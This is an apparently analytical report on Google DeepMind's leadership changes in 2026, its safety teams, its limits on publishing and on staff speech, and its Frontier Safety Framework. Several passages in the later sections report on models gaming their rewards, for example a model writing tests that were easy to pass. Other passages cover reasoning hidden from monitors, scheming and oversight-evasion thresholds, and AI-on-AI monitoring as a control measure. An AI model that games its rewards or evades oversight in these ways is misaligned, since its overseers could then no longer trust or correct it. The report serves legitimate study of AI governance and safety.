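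Some employees thought Hassabis was hardly involved in Gemini. One engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" but that they had never seen Hassabis walking around the Gemini area of the office. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was present, worked both London and California hours, and regularly visited Mountain View. The engineer's remark is one person's impression, and a chief executive can make important decisions without walking around the office, but it fits the other accounts of how far Hassabis had withdrawn from Gemini.

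There is less evidence on whether Google consulted Hassabis when safety and revenue conflicted. Reuters, Fortune and Semafor published long accounts of his time in charge, and none describes him holding back a Gemini model on safety grounds against Google's wishes. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 came from weak performance, especially in coding. In April 2026, Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Whether or not Hassabis objected, his presence did not prevent the deal.

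Hassabis may still have stopped some decisions privately. A word from a trusted colleague would work by settling matters before they became disputes, and reporters would seldom hear of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a founder who quietly prevents bad decisions from one who goes along with them. An independent board can at least publish its votes, though the boards around DeepMind mostly published little.

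The pressure on anyone who wanted to slow down was also growing, because Alphabet had spent so much on computers that it needed products to run on them. Its capital spending had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since its 2004 stock market listing, even though revenue had risen 24%, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026).

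### The proposal for a standards body

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he gave up running the lab, Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that people could solve its technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time. They were not doing so, he said, because a commercial and geopolitical race was advancing the technology faster than anyone's understanding of it was growing.

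He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense, under a government agency's supervision. The new body would work roughly as follows:

- It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights.
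- Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release.
- Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
- Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs.

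In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other lab leaders. Shortly before the interview, the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call".

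Hassabis had given up on governance structures, yet he was now asking for one. He could answer that his earlier disappointment concerned a single company, and that rules binding every leading lab would make it easier for someone like him to win the argument inside Google. Still, by making the proposal he in effect conceded that his seat at Google is not enough by itself. He also made no promise in the essay about what Google would do if the body was never created.

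Like Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted outside testing before release and a body able to limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Amodei favoured a government agency like the one that regulates American aviation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation of technology, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a body of this kind.

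Critics doubted that companies would pay for a strict regulator. Kahn cited a consultancy's finding that FINRA gave no firm its high-risk warning label in the first year it could, although the consultancy thought at least 13 brokerages deserved one. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The independent majority that Hassabis wanted would help, but the labs would still provide most of the money, and the body would at first consult them on the design of its tests. Hassabis said it should later write tests that the labs could not see in advance.

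Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit for AI safety research, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Hassabis wanted the tests to prove "effective and robust" first. He did not say who would judge that or by when, so a lab that disliked the results could dispute the tests for years.

The slowdown is the boldest and least developed part of the plan. Hassabis gave it half a sentence and did not say who could order one, what would trigger it or how anyone would check that labs had complied. The rest of the plan controls the release of models, but a slowdown would have to control their development. A lab could use an unreleased model to build a stronger one without submitting anything for review, so review before release would come late for self-improving systems. Hassabis named control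 of such systems as a coming problem, and according to Cai's source, Brin was pushing Google's resources towards them.

### The change of 5 August 2026

Hassabis then left the job his theory depended on and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president, and nobody became chief executive.

Pichai wrote to staff that Google had to "accelerate" and stay at the frontier, and that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI and science. Kavukcuoglu got the first task, with control of Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, and Hassabis got the second. Until then Hassabis had, at least formally, been responsible both for building the models and for worrying about where they might lead. He can still try to persuade Kavukcuoglu, but he no longer controls how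 the models are built.

The messages published by Pichai and Hassabis make it fairly clear that Kavukcuoglu will make the decisions. He will "oversee" and "lead", while Hassabis will "advise" and "help influence what is to come". In an ordinary company, the chair heads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board at Google DeepMind, or any decision that would need the chair's consent. A Google spokesperson removed most of the remaining doubt by telling Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the lab.

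Neither message contains the word "safety". That means little by itself, because companies do not set out their safety policy in staff announcements, but Hassabis did write about building AI safely in his 2023 staff announcement about the merger. Kavukcuoglu came closest to the subject in a third memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He wrote that the mission to build AI "responsibly" had not changed, that his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

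Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that Google did not push him out. They said the move had been at least a year in the making, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and cared more about using AI for science and preventing it from accidentally causing a catastrophe. This account is more comfortable for Google than a forced exit would be, but the theory still fails, because the protection Hassabis offered lasted only as long as he wanted to manage a large product organisation, whereas a board seat keeps its powers when a new person fills it. His interest in the job seems to have run out just as he was telling the public that AGI was near.

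Hassabis may do more good in the new role. If the race between companies is the main danger, he could reasonably decide that his time is better spent in Washington than in meetings about Gemini. Pichai noted that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements. But governments listened to him partly because he ran a leading lab, and he can no longer order that lab to do what he recommends.

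### Absorbed or autonomous

Three engineers told Nolan that losing Hassabis without getting a new chief executive meant Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend, and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that power was not moving to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

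Some facts support Google's account. Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team, so he is not an outsider sent from headquarters. At a staff meeting the day after the announcement, the two men said that daily work would stay the same. That was plausible, since Kavukcuoglu had been running Gemini for more than a year.

But the engineers' account fits the reporting lines better. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai. Two of Cai's sources said employees learned at the same staff meeting that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into corporate Google. Senior people in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with the lab over scarce AI chips, which suggests they thought he would be more accommodating than Hassabis. A lab with its own leader can also have very little independence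 if that leader reports to the head of the parent company.

Research autonomy is harder to judge, because it could mean anything from choosing topics to refusing a product team's request. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was talking about scientific discovery, not safety, but he evidently thought such decisions would be easier to make outside a listed company.

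Some staff under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research that did not directly help train Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their teams or projects.

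## The safety teams' work, reporting lines and freedom to speak

Hassabis could take a safety concern straight to Pichai, but most people at Google who work full time on AI risk are further down the company. They test models, develop safety methods and serve on committees that review the lab's projects. Their influence depends on whom they report to and whether anyone has to take their advice. If nobody takes it, what they can say in public also matters.

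### Two councils and two teams

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the lab's general review body. According to Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's public statement of what it will and will not do with AI. The page names Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs. Ibrahim had become chief AI readiness officer by August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

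Legg leads a second body, the AGI Safety Council, which works with the first on extreme risks from powerful future systems. It is the only body at the lab that is both led by one of the 2010 founders and focused on the founders' original worry.

Google DeepMind describes the first council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, and the second as helping to "safeguard" the lab's work. Neither description includes a power to stop projects. The Frontier Safety Framework gives internal councils an approval step for some risky models, but Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions. Google does not publish the councils' votes or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell how often either has turned something down.

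The AGI safety team researches how to keep very capable AI aligned with human intentions. Its members can choose their methods and report what they find, but they do not decide what Google releases. In August 2024, three of the lab's safety researchers, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, described the team in a post called *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Half the team worked on alignment and half on the Framework, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The team was part of a larger organisation under Dragan, which also included the people who did safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Legg was the team's executive sponsor.

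The three said the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about a year and a half (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). They gave no headcount, so the team's size can't be worked out from these figures.

The responsibility team has about 90 people. They test whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they study chatbots' effects on users, including psychological ones. Their findings can inform release decisions, which others make.

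Google DeepMind's web page does not give the headcount or share of computing power for any of these groups. The missing compute figure matters more, because safety researchers cannot run experiments on the largest models without enough chips, however many of them there are. Their experiments compete for scarce chips with Gemini and Google's paying cloud customers.

### The April 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is the lab's fullest account of how it hopes to make AGI safe. In the 145-page paper, Shah and colleagues, including Legg and Dragan, define AGI as a system at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and say it could plausibly exist by 2030. Fortune (2025) highlighted the paper's inclusion of risks that "permanently destroy humanity" among the possible severe harms, and reported that some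 experts found the idea of AGI too vague and the timeline too uncertain to evaluate. The complaint about vagueness has some force, since people can disagree about which tasks belong in the range. The uncertain timeline matters less, because Shah and colleagues wanted measures that Google could put in place at short notice whenever the technology arrived.

They sort the risks by what goes wrong:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes. An example is a hacker who has it attack a power grid.
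- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it. It might overload a power line because it does not know that the line needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

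The paper is almost entirely about misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expected ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual deployment, to deal with many mistakes. They left structural risks aside because one developer cannot fix them alone. This is a reasonable way to divide up technical work, but a lab could carry out everything in the paper and still be in a race with other labs, which is a structural risk and the danger Hassabis has talked about most.

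The plan assumes that AI will continue to come from roughly today's methods, chiefly training large neural networks with a great deal of data and computing power. It also assumes that AI's abilities will not stop at the human level, that very powerful systems could arrive soon, though nobody knows when, and that AI may speed up its own improvement, much as I. J. Good argued in 1965. Finally, it assumes that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that abilities will not leap far ahead without a matching jump in computing power and research effort.

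The fifth and last assumption, that progress is continuous, matters most because it lets researchers try a safety method on today's models and expect to learn something about the next ones. Without continuity, a method could pass every test and then fail on the first system able to defeat it. The fourth assumption makes the fifth less reassuring. Continuity describes how ability grows with effort, not how long that takes, so several "small" steps could go by in a few weeks once AI does most of the research.

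To prevent misuse, the lab first works out which abilities would let someone cause severe harm, then tests whether a model has them. If it does, Google has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could strip out its safeguards. Google also has to stop users from accessing the dangerous ability, by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and limiting who has access. Testers then attack these defences to check whether they are good enough.

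Misalignment is harder because the AI may be working against the test. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is to train a model to have the right aims. People give a model feedback on its answers during training, but at some point they will no longer understand the answers well enough to judge them. The researchers therefore want AI systems to help judge them. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers and a person decides which has the better case, on the theory that a flaw should be easier to expose than to hide.

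The second line is meant to work even if the first has failed. Google would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, giving it only the access it needs while other systems monitor it and report anything suspicious to a person. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, would support both lines.

A second line is sensible, but it is less independent of the first than it looks, because both rely on AI systems to check AI systems. If the checker comes from the same training process as the model it checks, it may share that model's blind spots or even its aims. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that many of their methods were immature. Their research plan did not commit Google to wait for the research to succeed before building AGI.

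### What the team has found, and whether it reaches Gemini

Some of the team's results from just before and since then fill in parts of this plan. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, where a model gets high marks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, sometimes over several steps. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software, and earned a reward if its code passed its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass.

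This happens because ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for everything that follows. It adjusts the action at step t to raise the total r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) and so on, where r is the reward at each step. MONA uses only r(t) + a(t), where a(t) is an overseer's opinion of whether the step looks good for the future. Writing a weak test then earns nothing extra when the code passes it later. In the experiments, MONA prevented multi-step tricks even when the overseer could not have spotted them. However, the model cannot discover a clever long-term plan unless the overseer recognizes its value, and a lab in a hurry may not want to accept that limit.

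Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of bad intent. But earlier research had found that models often leave out the real reason for an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) separates reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. When a task was hard enough to require the written steps, models could hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. This is encouraging for the second line of defence as long as models have to reason in readable text, because the monitor would miss a model that could do the same task without writing out its steps.

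The best evidence that the team's research reaches Gemini began with a failure in its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The team had put a lot of effort into the tool, but in March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported that it did worse than a much simpler one, the linear probe, at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, especially when the prompts differed from those in training. The team cut back its work on the autoencoders.

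A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model handles a request. It needs very little extra computing, because the model has already done most of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs that a user wanted help with a cyberattack. Existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New designs handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed more varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations over many turns. Combining the probes with a second language model that examines requests gave good accuracy with little computing. Google used the findings in developing probes that it now runs in public versions of Gemini.

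Ethics research has had some effect too. A 267-page report on AI agents by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the lab, and his team treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that flatters its user may please them but still serve them badly. Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of Gabriel's work, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which relays a Guardian profile.

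A lab that cared only about profit would certainly pay for the probes, which make Gemini less likely to feature in a news story about a cyberattack and are cheaper than the alternative. It would probably also pay for some research on reward hacking, since customers do not want a coding assistant that fakes its tests. The rule against posing as a person is slightly better evidence of other motives, because a chatbot that seemed human might keep some users talking for longer. But regulators also care about this, and European law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

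Work on AI that might scheme against its developers is harder to explain by profit alone. It may not be profitable for years, and competitors can read the results for free. Publishing a failure, as Smith and colleagues did, helps them avoid the same mistake. A commercial lab might fund some of this work anyway to hire researchers who would otherwise go elsewhere. The team's existence still suggests that someone who controls a budget at Google cares about more than the next product, but without figures for staff and compute it is hard to say how much.

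### Closer to the models, then further away

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the teams moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing. Google said the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer.

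In September 2026 Google moved the responsibility team out of the lab and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal first reported the move in late August after seeing the internal email that announced it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The move was part of a wider reorganisation that brought more of the lab into the rest of the company.

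Members of the team objected because they thought the move would make their research less independent, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report. They also feared they would no longer know what the Gemini developers were doing and so couldn't ask the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

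Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety" for its models and products.

In 2024 Google said it wanted responsibility staff near the models, and in 2026 it said it wanted them near one another. Which reason is better depends on the job. People who write rules for a dozen Google products may well benefit from sitting together, wherever that is. But people who test whether a new Gemini model could help with bioweapons need early access to the model and to the engineers who trained it, so the 2024 reason suits them much better. Google did not explain why the 2024 reason had stopped applying.

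The objection about independence is more complicated. While the team was in the lab, it belonged to the organisation whose models it tested, and auditors do not usually report to the people they audit. Moving it out could in principle have made it more independent. But global affairs also has an interest in the results, because its job is to persuade governments to treat Google well, and a finding that Gemini harms some users or helps with weapons makes that harder. A separate safety division that answered directly to Pichai or to Alphabet's board would have avoided both problems.

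The lab had not kept safety and policy strictly apart before the move, either. Tom Lue, a vice president at Google DeepMind, oversees its legal and public policy teams as well as its frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue*. So the change may be smaller than it sounds for some staff. The refused transfers are more worrying, because they suggest that people who did the testing thought they could do it better from inside the lab, and that Google preferred to keep the team together.

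The new reporting line may matter little if the team still gets new models early enough to find problems before release. But if the team has to ask another division for access, the developers can limit its work without overruling it, by being slow to answer.

### What staff can publish and say

Staff who lose an argument inside the company could still take it outside, and Google has made this harder in several ways.

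Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former researchers said that the review process had become tougher, that the lab delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look bad beside its rivals.

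One employee told the newspaper that the lab had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than other models, especially GPT-4. The same employee said the lab had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the lab replied that the lab does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and still publishes hundreds of papers a year. They said the new rules spared researchers from spending time on work that could never be published.

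Keeping a commercially valuable method secret is normal, and it might even slow the AI race a little. Holding back evidence that Gemini is less safe than a rival is much worse, because customers and regulators need that comparison. But the claim about Gemini comes from a single anonymous employee. The safety team has published a good deal since then, including its own failures, so the publication rules have not stopped safety research in general, though they may well have stopped some papers that would have embarrassed Google.

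A former press officer at the lab said in 2026 that there was a ban on discussing extinction risk. If there was, it cannot have applied to everyone throughout the lab's history. In May 2023 Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ibrahim also signed it. The April 2025 paper discusses the subject openly. In August 2025 Amanda Carl Pratt, who ran the lab's corporate communications, told Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) that one of her priorities was helping people understand AGI and "how we can do it responsibly".

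The press officer could still be right about an earlier period, or about what the press office would let people say to journalists. A company can let its scientists discuss extinction in a technical paper while keeping the word out of product launches. Pratt mentions responsibility but not catastrophe when describing her work, and she told Axios that hype kept her awake. Hassabis was also vague in his July 2026 essay. He noted that experts disagree about the dangers but did not say that some of them think a catastrophe is more likely than not.

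Employment contracts contain the most direct limit on speech. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that many DeepMind staff had signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company, as a condition of employment. The clause applies even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. It goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, because it can cover a critical opinion based entirely on public facts.

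Staff petitioned their managers to remove the clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). A Google spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also said it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and it has begun leaving it out of new contracts.

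Google may not be able to enforce the clause in every case. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to somebody's health. But the conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter than those for telling an employer or a regulator, and a researcher who thinks a legal product may lead to disaster in a few years might not meet them. The researcher would have to hire a lawyer to find out. One employee told the Post that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

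The issue was not new to Google. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let former employees raise concerns about risk in public (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). One signatory, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said he had no particular complaint about his employer, and he kept his job. More than two years after the letter, Google still had the clause in existing contracts.

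Some current and former researchers have spoken publicly anyway. Josh Engels, who had recently left the AGI safety team, warned in September 2026 that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026). Bilal Chughtai, another former researcher at the lab, warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Both had worked on the Gemini probes. Alex Turner criticised Google's Pentagon deal on X while he was a research scientist at the lab (Fortune, 2026), and later resigned.

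The clause has therefore not silenced everyone. But Engels and Chughtai were warning about AI in general, which does not necessarily disparage Google, and Turner criticised the company over a contract that the press was already covering. The clause is more likely to deter someone who knows something specific and unflattering, such as a safety test that Google cut short or a warning that managers ignored. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from another general forecast. Dropping the clause from new contracts does little about this, because the old contracts still bind the people who have been at the lab longest and have the most to tell.

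## How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google's safety researchers can test a model and warn about it, but they do not decide whether the company releases it. The closest thing Google has to a rule that could hold back a dangerous model is the Frontier Safety Framework, a 20-page document on severe risks from its most capable models. The current version is 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. In August, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) still described it as the latest version.

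Under the Framework, Google identifies the risks, tests what a model could do without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and decides whether to accept it. Most of this process depends on the tests. If a model falls below every threshold, Google treats it as acceptable to release and does not have to write a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A test that misses a dangerous ability would therefore exempt the model from most of the later checks.

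### The thresholds

Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It calls this threshold a critical capability level. In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
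|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Critical | Help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
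| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None |
| AI research and development | Critical (acceleration) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
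| AI research and development | Critical (automation) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The wording of the cyber threshold is typical. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers could manage without generative AI. Expected harm is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model that raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by two percentage points would add $1 billion a year in expected harm. Google gives no figure for "severe", so nobody outside the company can tell whether that would count.

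Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, their review of one of the lab's safety arguments. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They noted that Shah and colleagues, in the lab's April 2025 paper on AGI safety, had left it to society to decide what counts as severe. Leaving the decision to society is reasonable, but society has not agreed on an answer, and Google has to apply some standard every time it tests a model.

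The gap matters most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, pointed out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the tracked and critical levels for these weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain the difference.

Another weakness of the acceleration threshold is that a model reaches it only once it "has been used" to speed up AI progress, which is the event Google wants to be ready for. Google relies on an earlier alert to give it time to prepare. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research by October, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

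### How Google tests a model

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions of the same model, it starts with a simpler check of measures such as size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a material gain in capability was enough to trigger a full assessment, although Google could reuse any earlier work that still held.

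The main tests are "early warning evaluations". Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because a determined attacker would do the same. When testing a model's ability to do AI research, Google may also look at how much its own research has sped up, since it does not expect anyone else to try much harder to automate such research.

A model could pass one assessment and then, after a few months of further training, reach a critical level before the next one. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google has to examine it more closely and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of extra safeguards, but if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Version 3.0 suggested adding more tests in that situation. Google could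 have a good reason to change a threshold, such as a test that turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

Google can also skip the full assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. This is sensible when outside experts need early access to look for problems, but it means some people outside Google may use a model before Google has finished assessing what it can do.

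### From a test score to a release

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes in some detail how a cyber alert leads to a decision. Google assessed the model in November 2025 under version 3.0 of the framework, but the cyber threshold has not changed since.

Google began with at least ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI might automate. Google wanted to turn a model's test score into an estimate of how much cheaper the model would make an attack.

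Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, to test skills such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro could run commands, write scripts and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. In two cases it used a shortcut that the designers had not intended, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved both properly, and Google counted them.

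This score put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed, and made the old test nearly useless for measuring stronger models. Google had expected this and had prepared 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Outside testers found that it was faster than people at some tasks but still had trouble with hard ones. Google's experts concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, so it did not need a safety case. Google released it with the same kinds of safeguards it already used, as a precaution.

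The decision may well have been right, but a score of zero is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The threshold is about how much a model helps attackers, and a model can help a criminal group without being able to carry out a whole attack alone. If the group can already break into a network and needs help only with the exploit, a model that solves 11 of 12 hard single tasks could save it a lot of money. Google's cost estimates were meant to capture this kind of help, but Google relied on the failed complete attacks to explain the result and gave no figure for how much cheaper the model would make a real attack.

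Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and about 87% of the time with 200. Google did not specify how many attempts Gemini 3 Pro had at the new challenges, and it called the results preliminary.

If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached that level and adds the corresponding safeguards. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the level, but Google's own experts decide whether that has been shown.

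### Safeguards and the safety case

Security measures protect a model's weights from theft. Google describes the strength of this protection using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google added its own level, 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. These include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and a round-the-clock response team.

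Deployment measures limit what people can do with a model that Google still controls. They include refusals, monitoring, account closures and identity checks. After testers have attacked these defences, Google considers how well they held up, how many people will have access, how often similar misuse has happened, and what rival models can already do. A limited release can be acceptable when the remaining risk is too high for a public one. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026.

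The Frontier Safety Framework requires Google to have adequate deployment measures for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation only before an external release. For misalignment and AI research, it also requires them before "high-risk" internal uses, such as having a model build Google's security systems or automate AI research. Google can continue training without these measures in both cases, because only the security condition applies to further development, and Google can meet that condition by judging its existing security adequate. This is a large gap for a lab whose founders feared what AGI itself might do. If a model could replace any of Google's AI research teams, Google could keep making it more capable without first showing that it was under control, as long as it kept the model out of high-risk work.

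A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case. Researchers at the lab published an example in 2025 about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. They then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The argument is appealing because it does not require Google to prove that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do.

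In their review, Barrett and colleagues disputed the first premise, citing cases where people caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

These examples are only partly relevant. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and neither company had an employee trying to hide something from colleagues, which is the situation the safety case was about. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do severe harm before anyone reacts, and a misaligned model with access to the right system might need only one such change.

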